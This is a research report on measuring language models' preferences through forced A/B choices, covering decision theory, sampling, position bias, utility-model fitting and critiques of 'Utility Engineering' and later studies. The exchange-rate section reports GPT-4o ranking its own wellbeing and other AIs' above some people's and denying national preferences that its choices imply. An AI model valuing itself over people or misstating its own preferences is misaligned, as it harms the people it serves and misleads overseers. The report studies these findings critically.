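# Inferring AI systems' preferences from forced choices, and what such choices cannot reveal

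## Preferences, choices and the forced-choice question

A language model is a program that continues text one word or piece of a word at a time, so when given a question it can produce an answer. Several research groups have recently tried to find out what such models value by making them choose between outcomes. The researchers describe two outcomes, ask which one the model would prefer, and permit only the answers "A" and "B". They repeat this for thousands of pairs, look for a set of numbers, one per outcome, that would account for the answers, and interpret each number as the value the model places on that outcome. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 23 models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth.

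Researchers want such measurements partly for practical reasons. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with preferences among tasks may steer conversations towards the tasks it prefers, or work less hard on the others, and anyone who deploys it would want to predict that. They also raise a concern about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because a model acting on a user's behalf may have preferences that clash with the user's. Some philosophers think that a being with preferences may have interests that count morally, so the measurements also bear on the debate about AI welfare. All of these uses assume that the letters "A" and "B" express preferences, a word that economists and philosophers use in a fairly exact sense.

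### Preference and utility

A preference is a comparison between options. Someone may like a flat by the park, but she has a preference only once she compares it with another, such as one by the station. Rubinstein (2012), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, explains the idea with an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, a person must tick exactly one of three boxes: she prefers x to y, she prefers y to x, or she is indifferent. Economists write x ≻ y if she strictly prefers x, and x ∼ y if she is indifferent, meaning she considers the two equally good. They often combine both into one relation, x ≽ y, which means that x is at least as good as y.

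Standard theory imposes two conditions. Completeness requires that for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent between them, so she can compare any two flats. Transitivity requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. If the park flat is at least as good as the station flat, and the station flat is at least as good as the bakery flat, then the park flat must be at least as good as the bakery flat.

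The usual argument for transitivity is that a person who violates it can lose money for nothing. Suppose the tenant strictly prefers the park flat to the station flat, the station flat to the bakery flat, and the bakery flat to the park flat. If she starts with the bakery flat, she would pay a little to swap it for the station flat, a little more to swap that for the park flat, and a little more again to get the bakery flat back. Yet people often violate transitivity. Rubinstein gave students 36 comparisons between travel packages, and only 57 of the 458 who responded avoided intransitive triples. Many of the violations involved one Paris weekend that was listed twice, with its price and hotel in a different order. A few cycles in a language model's answers would therefore not set it apart from people.

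An ordinal utility function assigns a number u to each option so that u(x) ≥ u(y) if and only if x ≽ y. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences that follow the numbers must have both properties, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive. For the converse, *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) constructs the function by assigning 1 to the worst option, or to all the options tied for worst, then 2 to the worst of those remaining, and so on until every option has a number. For a tenant who ranks the park flat first, the station and bakery flats equal second, and a flat by the motorway last, this gives utilities of 3, 2, 2 and 1.

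These numbers record only an order. The values 5, −1, −1 and −17 would represent the same tenant equally well, so the distances between the numbers mean nothing, and neither do their averages. Suppose a coin toss will give her either the park flat or the motorway flat. On the first set of numbers the toss averages 2, the same as the station flat. On the second set it averages −6, well below the station flat's −1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes the same point with other figures and draws the standard conclusion that, to learn how much better one option is than another, one normally needs the person's preferences over gambles as well. Leonard Savage's axioms of 1954 are one account of what those preferences must be like.

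Completeness is the more doubtful condition here. On a view popular among economists, a preference is just a choice or a disposition to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that completeness then holds automatically wherever the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person can lack such a judgement about two flats even when she has to choose one. A forced-choice question is stricter than Rubinstein's questionnaire because it removes the option of indifference too. A model that always returns a letter has followed the instructions, but that alone is no evidence that it has a preference about every pair.

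### How a language model chooses

*Utility Engineering* tells the model that two options describe observations about the state of the world and asks which of the implied states it would prefer. Option A might be that the model receives a pet parrot, and option B that AIs gain the legal right to own property. The prompt ends with an instruction to reply with only "A" or "B".

What comes back is a draw from a probability distribution. Models handle text in units called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a symbol. At every step the model computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out how a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

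$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the user or developer controls. The software then either takes the most probable token, which is greedy decoding, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, which is sampling.

Suppose that almost all the probability falls on "A" and "B", and that the score for "A" is higher by 1. At temperature 1, which *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes as the model's learned distribution without modification, the chance of "A" is about 73%. It falls to 62% at temperature 2 and rises to 88% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of "A" approaches certainty, even if its lead is only 0.01. A model that gives the same answer every time at temperature zero may therefore lean towards it only very slightly, and we cannot tell from the answers alone whether the lean is slight or strong.

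This is one reason to ask the same question repeatedly at a higher temperature. Mazeika and colleagues put most prompts to the model ten times at temperature 1. Ten samples still give only a rough estimate, since a model with a 73% chance of answering "A" will usually do so between six and nine times. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the settings for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the average utilities they fitted hardly changed with temperature. The number of samples mattered more, at least for GPT-4o.

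Statisticians in economics use the softmax formula, under the name "multinomial logit", to describe how people choose among a few alternatives. Although the same formula can describe both, variation in a model's answers differs from a person's wavering because it depends in part on a temperature setting that somebody else has chosen, which has no equivalent in people.

Researchers must also decide what to count as the answer. Some read the model's written reply, while others compare the probabilities it assigns to each answer letter as the first token. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two methods on chat models and found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the written answers. It raised particular concern about sensitive questions that models were likely to refuse. For example, a model about to write "I can't choose" still assigns some small probability to "A" and to "B",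 so comparing only those two probabilities would record a preference where the written reply would be a refusal.

The order of the options can also affect the choice. Rubinstein's definition of preferences requires that comparing x with y give the same result as comparing y with x, and he adds that people tend to favour the first option. Language models have similar habits, known as position bias. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it answered "A" whichever option had that label. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was 10,000 dollars, and the car in both orders when the sum was 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" on pairs where it had no clear favourite.

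Asking in both orders and pooling the answers turns "always A" into an even split. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the split as indifference, and they report that their utility functions fit the data much better after pooling. That is good evidence that the letter carried no information about the outcomes. It is weaker evidence of strict indifference, because a model that could not rank a car against any sum in some middle range might give the same answers. A jump from 3,000 to 10,000 dollars is too large to distinguish indifference from an inability to rank. Position bias persists in newer models. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models in 2026 and found a large bias in several of them. They randomised the order on every trial and estimated the effect of position separately to remove it from the results.

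### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what an agent says it would prefer when the answer has no consequences. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from the agent's choices. The two can differ. For example, a tenant may say she would pay extra for a garden and then sign for the cheaper flat without one.

Papers on AI use "revealed" in a stricter and a looser sense. The looser sense covers any preference inferred from choices, including choices in an imagined situation. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) contrasts the principles a model endorses in reply to abstract prompts, its "stated" preferences, with the decisions it makes in concrete scenarios, its "revealed" ones. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) also calls choices in written moral dilemmas "revealed". The usage can shift within a single paper. Mazeika and colleagues say their method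 mainly elicits stated preferences, but their appendix on robustness describes the same models' answers to the same kind of question as "revealed preferences".

Wang and colleagues reject the looser sense. In one scenario from *Alignment Revisited*, the model is put in control of a runaway trolley and has to say whether it would divert it. The trolley was fictional, and Wang and colleagues see no reason to think that the model thought it was facing a real choice. In their own experiments, the model names one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then has to do it. It might choose between sorting a short list alphabetically and sorting one twice as long, or between answering two different questions from the website Quora. For long professional assignments, Wang and colleagues cut the work off after 300 tokens to save money, but the model could not have known this when it chose.

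The rest of this report uses "revealed preference" only in the strict sense of a preference inferred from choices whose consequences the chooser faces. Answers about imagined dilemmas count as stated preferences, whatever the original paper called them. By this standard, most published measurements concern stated preferences, as Wang and colleagues complain. Their own design attaches a consequence to the choice. However, they assume that a language model is worse off for doing a tedious task, as a person in an economics experiment is worse off for losing money, and this is harder to establish.

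### When there may be no preference to find

Some researchers use an expanded choice, in which the model may also give answers such as "equal" or "it depends". When Mahajan and colleagues allowed these two answers in abstract comparisons between values such as truthfulness and privacy, the 24 models tested used them in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Under forced choice, the models would have had to pick one value in each comparison.

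An arbitrary pick, or a failure to pick, can mean at least four things. The agent may be indifferent. If the tenant finds the station and bakery flats equally good, a slightly lower rent on either would make her prefer it. The options may instead be incomparable for her, meaning that she neither prefers one nor considers them equal, perhaps because one is near her work and the other near her mother. A slightly lower rent would then still leave her without a preference. She may also not know something relevant, such as how noisy it is at night or how much she would mind the noise, and finding out would give her a preference. Or she may be following a rule against answering. An estate agent whose employer forbids staff to recommend one flat over another will decline the question whatever she thinks of the flats, and developers train language models to decline some questions in much the same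 way.

Rubinstein designed his questionnaire to exclude several of these possibilities. He expressly disallows replies such as "They are incomparable", "I don't know what x is" and "It depends on the circumstances", and he tells his students that this is a modelling assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap in preferences: those that more knowledge or reflection would close in exactly one way, those that could close in several ways, and those that nothing would close. Its candidate for the last kind is the choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A language model given that choice as a forced-choice question will very probably return a letter. Further tests, with altered options, added information or more permitted answers, are needed to tell which of the four conditions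 produced the letter.

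## From pairwise choices to a utility function

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Asking a model about every pair ten times in each order would take about 2.5 million answers, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about a selection of pairs and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. Their claims about what language models value depend on how well that statistical model fits the answers, and on what a good fit means.

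### Collecting the choices

The outcomes are short sentences, many of them addressed to the model. In one, global poverty falls by 10%. In others, the model receives $10 or $500,000, becomes a fry cook at McDonald's, or spends six hours helping an author edit a novel. Of the 23 models, 18 were open-source and five were proprietary. They date from 2023 and 2024, so they are several generations behind the models of 2026.

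The researchers choose pairs in rounds. They first pair each outcome with the same number of randomly chosen others, ask the model about those pairs, and fit provisional utilities to the answers. From the pairs they have not yet asked about, they then pick ones in which the two provisional utilities are close and the outcomes have so far appeared in few comparisons. The model answers these, the researchers refit the utilities, and the cycle repeats. Close pairs are more informative because once it is clear that a model would rather receive 500,000 dollars than see an asteroid devastate the Earth, asking again adds almost nothing. Mazeika and colleagues report that this procedure gives more accurate utilities than the same number of randomly chosen questions.

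As an optional last step, researchers fill in some of the pairs they didn't ask about. They add the predicted answer to the data wherever the fitted utilities clearly favour one outcome, then fit the utilities again. This can make the estimates more stable, but the added answers are not evidence that the preferences are coherent, because they are predicted by assuming coherence.

### The Thurstonian model

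A language model's answers rarely meet the conditions for a utility function exactly. The model may choose the car over the money seven times in ten, and here and there its choices may run in a circle. A random utility model allows for this by letting the utility of each option vary from one choice to the next. Mazeika and colleagues use a version that goes back to a 1927 paper by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. On each occasion the chooser draws a utility for both outcomes from bell-shaped normal distributions and picks the outcome with the higher draw. If the draws are independent, the probability of choosing x over y is

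$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

Suppose x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The variances sum to 1, so the difference in averages is divided by √1 = 1, and the probability of choosing x over y is Φ(1), or about 84%. If each variance were 2, the difference would be divided by √4 = 2, and the probability would fall to Φ(0.5), or about 69%. The same difference in averages produces a less reliable choice when the variances are larger.

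The formula is useful because it predicts answers to questions that nobody has asked. Suppose a third outcome, w, has an average of 2 and the same variance of 0.5. The chooser should prefer w to x 84% of the time and x to y 84% of the time, so she should prefer w to y about 98% of the time. With 500 outcomes, the researchers use 500 averages and 500 variances to account for up to 124,750 probabilities. An arbitrary set of answers would not fit the formula well, so we learn something about the answers when the fit is good.

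The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every average changes no predicted choice, and neither does doubling every average while quadrupling every variance. The distance between two outcomes relative to the fluctuation in the choices is meaningful, which makes the scale more informative than an ordinal utility function. But this distance measures how reliably the chooser picks one option over the other, which can differ from how strongly they prefer it. A tenant offered two flats that are identical except that one is a pound a month cheaper will take the cheaper one every time, although she hardly cares about a pound. She may waver between a flat by the park and one by the station, although far more is at stake. A utility scale based only on how often she chooses each flat would put the two nearly identical flats further apart.

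The tenant's case also breaks the independence assumption, because whatever changes her view of one of the identical flats changes her view of the other. The same may be true of a language model comparing 500 saved lives with 600. Mazeika and colleagues also ran tests with gambles, the usual way to learn about distances between utilities, but their basic fit does not use them.

The Bradley–Terry model is a close relative that replaces the normal distribution with a logistic one. Each item i has a score θ, and the probability of choosing i over j is

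$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

This is the softmax formula for two options at temperature 1. A score difference of about 1.67 gives the 84% in the earlier example.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the resemblance to softmax is exact. Adding random noise of a particular shape, scaled by the temperature, to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total gives the softmax probabilities. Any language model that samples its answers therefore behaves as a random utility model within a single prompt, whatever it has or has not learned to value. Buchanan and Foster add that the ranking within one prompt is transitive by construction, since every token has exactly one score. Evidence of coherence therefore has to come from comparing answers across prompts.

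### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues make that comparison in several ways and plot the results against each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, which they use as a proxy for general capability.

Larger models were more decisive. Their answers to a given pair were further from an even split and more consistent across variations of the same comparison. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a form of emerging completeness, but acknowledge that decisive answers could still form a random arrangement. Some of the trend may instead reflect skill at matching a letter to the content of an option. MMLU rewards this skill, and a model that is poor at it will give unsteady answers to a forced-choice question whatever it prefers.

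Cycles became rarer as models got larger, and in the largest models the probability of a cycle in a randomly sampled triple of outcomes fell below 1%. A model choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight equally likely patterns are cycles, so the largest models are far from random. However, the test is lenient because a triple drawn at random from such varied outcomes will often contain a catastrophe, a trivial outcome and a large gift, which even a very noisy chooser should rank consistently.

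The researchers fitted utilities to some of the pairs and also tested them on pairs they had held back. They counted a prediction as correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. This accuracy rose steadily with scale and is the most direct evidence that the answers have a common order, although the scoring treats a 51% majority and a 99% majority alike.

The last piece of evidence comes from models' activations, the numbers each layer computes as a model processes text. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of these numbers, to predict the average and variance of an outcome's utility from the activations the model produced when reading that outcome alone. In larger models, and at deeper layers, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to the answers. So the activations contain information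 about where an outcome will rank before the model reads the alternative. A successful probe does not establish that the model uses this information when it chooses, because activations also contain much information that does not affect a given answer.

### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results in *Utility Engineering* concern how models trade off human lives. Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes that vary the number N of some good X, such as lives in a given country, and fitted utilities to them as before. They then drew a curve through the utilities for each good:

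$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X$$

Because utility is logarithmic in N, each doubling of N adds the same amount, so going from 1 life to 2 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The slope a determines how much a doubling adds, and b is the utility of a single unit. Mazeika and colleagues report that the curves fit very closely in most cases, and they excluded any good for which the mean squared error exceeded 0.05.

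An exchange rate comes from asking what number N of one good has the same utility as a number M of another. Setting the two curves equal and solving for N gives

$$N = \exp\left(\frac{a_Y \ln(M) + b_Y - b_X}{a_X}\right)$$

Suppose the slopes for American and Japanese lives are both 0.5 and the Japanese curve lies 1.15 higher (these figures are invented). One Japanese life then has the same utility as e^2.3, or about 10, American lives. Mazeika and colleagues report that rate for GPT-4o, and a similar rate of about 10 Christian lives to 1 atheist life. When wellbeing was measured in years of healthy life, GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

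Small errors in the fitted utilities can change these rates a lot, because the rate depends exponentially on the gap between the two curves. The utilities run from about −3 to 3, and if the gap were 0.8 rather than 1.15, the rate would be 5 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. An error that would barely change the ranking can therefore halve or double the rate. The rate is also a single number only if the slopes are equal. If the slope were 0.6 for Japanese lives and 0.5 for American ones, the rate in the invented example would be 10 to 1 for one life and about 40 to 1 for a thousand. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get one rate per pair of goods.

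It is also not entirely clear what the model is comparing. The prompt describes the options as observations about the world, so a reader could take the question as a choice between two pieces of news. News that ten people in one country survived an illness is also evidence of how common the illness is there and how good the hospitals are, which someone deciding which patients to treat would have no reason to consider. The close logarithmic fit does not show which reading a model adopts, since an orderly valuation of news would fit just as well. The order of the countries is therefore better supported than the ratios, but neither is good evidence of whom GPT-4o would save.

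### Gaps that two answers cannot record

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might not have a preference about every pair of outcomes. They represent preferences as a graph in which each edge joins two outcomes and points away from the preferred one, so a missing preference is a missing edge. But forced-choice questions produce either an edge or an even split for every pair they cover, and the researchers treat an even split as indifference. The only edges missing from their data are for pairs they did not ask about, and the Thurstonian formula gives a probability for those too.

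Even a perfectly decisive chooser can have gaps in its preferences, so greater decisiveness does not rule them out. Suppose a tenant prefers one flat to another only if it is nearer both to her work and to her mother. When one flat is nearer her work and the other is nearer her mother, she has no preference, but if forced to choose, she always names the one nearer her work. When she does have a preference, the flat she prefers is also the one nearer her work. All her answers therefore follow distance from work, so they contain no cycles and a utility function will predict every one of them. Yet if the two distances are unrelated across the flats on offer, she has no preference in half of all pairs. Only adding an answer such as "neither" or "it depends" could reveal this.

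A more recent set of tests uses "completeness" in a very different sense from decision theory. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, giving the expected annual return and the standard deviation, a measure of risk, for each. The models had to answer with a single token. The completeness index is the share of probability that falls on the permitted letters or, for proprietary models, the share of sampled replies that contain one, so a model that always returned a permitted letter would score 1. Buchanan and Foster themselves describe the index as a measure of whether the model keeps to the options offered. Most models scored above 0.96. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758, so about a quarter of its probability went to other tokens. A model inclined to reply that the choice depends on the investor's age would score lower on this index.

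The other indices are more informative. Reflexivity requires a model to treat identical options alike. Buchanan and Foster paired each of 170 portfolios with itself and compared the probabilities the model gave the two answer letters. An even split scores 1, a split of 84% to 16% scores 0.32, and a model that always gives the same letter scores 0. Transitivity is the share of triples in which the third comparison agrees with the first two. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds of choosing one portfolio over another to stay the same when the researchers add a third that is plainly worse than both.

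| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
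| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

All twelve models also preferred a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk whenever one was available. The low reflexivity scores reflect position bias alone, because the portfolios being compared were identical. Buchanan and Foster consider them harmless, since someone who receives either portfolio has lost nothing. For the other tests, they cancelled the bias by presenting every menu in both orders.

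The failures of independence matter more for fitted utilities. The best index in the table, 0.920, corresponds to a change of about 17% in the odds between the two original portfolios, and the worst, 0.122, to a change by a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster suspect that position bias is partly responsible, since Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 14B do badly on both measures. But the two measures are only loosely related. Gemma 2 9B treats identical portfolios fairly evenly and still scores only 0.327 on independence, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scores 0 on identical portfolios and 0.802 on independence. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering of the portfolios is fairly stable but the intensity of its preferences is not. If that holds beyond portfolios, it casts doubt on the exchange rates in particular, since these depend on the distances between utilities as well as their order.

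### Rankings of cities

A model can also produce an orderly ranking of things it has no preferences about. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks required subjective judgements: which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The car scenarios came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people judged such cases. The other two tasks had correct answers: which of two American cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four prompt wordings, the items in both orders, and randomly chosen letters as labels.

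On the city task, a single ordering was enough to describe the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B. The Bradley–Terry scores of Gemma 4 31B also closely tracked the cities' true populations. Essentially the same method yields utilities for outcomes, but here the scores measure the model's beliefs about size rather than a preference for New York over Denver, because the prompt asked about size.

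Mazeika and colleagues regard coherence as evidence that models do more than repeat opinions from their training data, since unrelated opinions would not fall into one order. Coherence is fair evidence against unrelated opinions, but the city scores are coherent too, because the model applies one standard throughout. When the prompt asks which state of the world the model would prefer, the standard may be the model's own preference, or it may equally be what most people would want or what a well-behaved assistant ought to say. An estate agent can rank flats consistently by what her clients like, and her ranking doesn't show where she would want to live. A linear probe does not distinguish these cases, since a model that ranks by any standard needs some information about how each item measures up to it.

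For another experiment in *Utility Engineering*, the researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states, two end states and the probabilities of moving from each starting state to each end state. They checked whether a model's utilities for the starting states matched those calculated from its utilities for the end states and the probabilities. The match was closer in larger models, and much poorer when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. Larger models therefore seem to rate a situation partly by what usually follows from it. Population figures have no such structure, so this is better evidence of something like valuing than a ranking alone. Even so, an agent predicting what her clients want would also rate hard work by the promotion it tends to bring.

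Two other results give the prediction account some support. More capable models had more similar utilities, even across developers, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. They also told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to the replies. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump. So the same weights can produce quite different utilities, depending on whom the prompt tells the model to be. Without such an instruction, the model may be answering as another character, the assistant that developers train it to play. If that character reliably governs what the model does, its utilities are still worth knowing.

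### One ranking or several

A utility function fitted to pooled answers can also average several different preference orderings. Suppose that a third of a model's answers follow the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each order is transitive, but in the pooled answers A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, and Chawla and colleagues propose that something like it causes the inconsistencies in language models' choices. They call the idea a "parliament of thoughts" and claim only that models behave as if they held several orderings.

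The researchers first tested whether a single noisy ordering could account for the data, using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, it must pick x over z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. A model with rates of 84%, 84% and 98% for these three pairs, in that order, passes. A model with rates of 84%, 84% and 60% fails, even though its majority choices contain no cycle, so the condition can detect inconsistencies that a count of cycles would miss.

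Some violations will occur by chance in any finite sample. To estimate how many, Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by their average success rate, found the best-fitting rule in which a larger lead in the ranking never lowers the chance of winning, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from that rule. For every model on every task, the real answers violated the condition by more than expected from the simulations, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed. The excess varied widely, averaging about nine percentage points per triple for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine task and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities.

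Chawla and colleagues go too far in saying that their result rules out any single ordering with noise, including the Thurstonian fit in *Utility Engineering*. The condition holds if the noise is the same for every item, but Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance to each outcome. Suppose x, y and z have averages of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.05 for x and y and 4 for z. The formula then gives x over y more than 99% of the time but x over z only 84% of the time, which violates the condition with just one ordering. However, the Thurstonian model cannot produce a cycle in the underlying majority choices, because the outcome with the higher average always has a better than even chance of being chosen. Chawla and colleagues do report such cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over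 the athlete.

Their own model is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each answer follows the scores of one of up to five orderings, picked at random according to their weights, except for a share of answers that are coin tosses. They summarise the weights as an effective number of orderings, which is 2 for two orderings of equal weight and about 1.4 when the weights are 90% and 10%. On the Moral Machine task this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. It does not seem to be a fixed trait of a model, since it was 3.12 for Gemma 4 31B on jokes. The highest values deserve some caution because, in trials on artificial data with known orderings, the fitting procedure worked well for up to four orderings and less well for five.

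A model with more orderings has more parameters, so it will nearly always fit the data it was built on more closely. Chawla and colleagues therefore divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the mixture to four and predicted the answers in the fifth, repeating this for each group. In most cases the mixture predicted the unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering. The gain was largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

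Better prediction is good evidence of structure in what had looked like noise, but it does not show that the structure consists of rival values, since factual tasks also produce several orderings. On one such task, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth largest American city, third in two of its orderings and forty-first in the one with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They interpret the several orderings on moral questions as plural values, although the statistics have the same form in both cases. They also concede that noise shared between comparisons could look like a mixture, and that they have no independent check on the orderings they infer.

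When there are several orderings, their average can mislead. The human answers to the Moral Machine split into two main orderings and a small remainder. One ordering, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women. The other, with 26%, protects doctors and executives at the expense of those groups. A single ranking would hide the second ordering, and it could still pass the accuracy test in *Utility Engineering*. If 70% of a model's answers follow one ordering and 30% follow another, with no noise in either, the majority answer on every pair matches the first. A utility function could then predict every majority correctly while leaving out the ranking behind three in ten individual answers.

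## What Savage's theorem proves and what it requires

The utilities in *Utility Engineering* depend on how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, which need not match how much better it considers that outcome. Decision theorists derive utility functions more strictly, from choices between actions whose results depend on facts the chooser does not know. Savage (1972) sets out seven postulates about such choices in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. He proves that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if she assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every consequence, and always took the action with the highest expected utility.

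### States, consequences and acts

Savage explains his terms with the example of making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and you have to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, and five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash |
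| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, and one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

Each column is a state, a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. If you also don't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, you split each column in two, giving four states. An event is a set of states. Each cell contains a consequence, which can be anything that may happen to the person. Each row is an act, which Savage defines as a function that assigns a consequence to every state.

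Acts in this sense include plans, so "Break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong" is one act, chosen once. At the limit, a person would choose a single plan for the rest of their life, a task Savage calls utterly ridiculous. In practice, people apply the theory to "small worlds" that ignore most distinctions, such as a world containing one egg. Savage admits that he cannot give general rules for choosing a small world.

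### The seven postulates

P1 requires preferences among acts to be complete and transitive, as in Rubinstein's questionnaire.

P2 is a formal version of what Savage calls the sure-thing principle. He introduces the principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats would. He therefore buys it without waiting for the result. According to P2, if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states should not affect which act the person prefers. Consider four bets on tomorrow's weather:

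| Bet | Rain in the morning | Rain only in the afternoon | Dry all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 | £0 | £50 |
| 2 | £0 | £10 | £50 |
| 3 | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| 4 | £0 | £10 | £0 |

Bets 1 and 2 pay the same on a dry day, and so do bets 3 and 4. Someone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 must therefore prefer bet 3 to bet 4.

P3 requires the ranking of consequences to be the same in every state, apart from states the person regards as virtually impossible. If she prefers £10 to nothing, she must prefer it both when it rains and when it doesn't. Savage considers someone who must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. She would want the suit if the picnic were near water and the racket if it were not, which looks like a violation. He replies that the real consequence is something like sitting on a beach with a new racket while one's friends swim, rather than just owning a racket.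 The value of that consequence does not change with the location, because its description already includes the location.

P4 requires that the prize does not affect which event a person would rather bet on. If she would rather bet on rain than on a late bus when the prize is £10, she must make the same choice when the prize is £1,000. P5 requires only that she prefers at least one consequence to another, which excludes people who don't care which consequence they get.

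P6 requires that sufficiently unlikely events make no difference to a strict preference. Suppose a tenant prefers the park flat to the station flat. For any consequence, however terrible, she must be able to divide the possible states into finitely many events, each so improbable that she would still prefer the park flat if it led to that consequence in that event alone. One such event might be a coin landing heads thirty times in a row. P6 therefore rules out infinitely bad consequences. It also requires infinitely many states, because a finite set of states cannot be divided indefinitely.

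P7 deals with acts that have infinitely many possible consequences. If the person considers one act at least as good as every consequence a second act might bring, she must consider the first act at least as good as the second.

Savage says the postulates can be read as predictions about behaviour, which he considers crude, or as standards of consistency like those of logic, which is how he mainly uses them. When he notices that his own preferences form a cycle, he feels uncomfortable and finds it easy to reverse one of them. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) objects that the argument for the postulates as standards relies on assumptions that experiments on people have refuted. Whether or not Shafer is right, a researcher who fits utilities to a model's answers needs the predictive reading, because the claim that a consistent agent ought to satisfy P2 is not evidence that GPT-4o does.

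P6 is hard to regard as a standard of rationality. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* distinguishes axioms about how people should act from axioms about the structure of the world, and puts P6 in the second group. Someone who recognises only two possible states can maximise expected utility and still violate P6. The postulates are therefore sufficient for Savage's conclusion, but not all of them are necessary.

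### From bets to probabilities, and from probabilities to utilities

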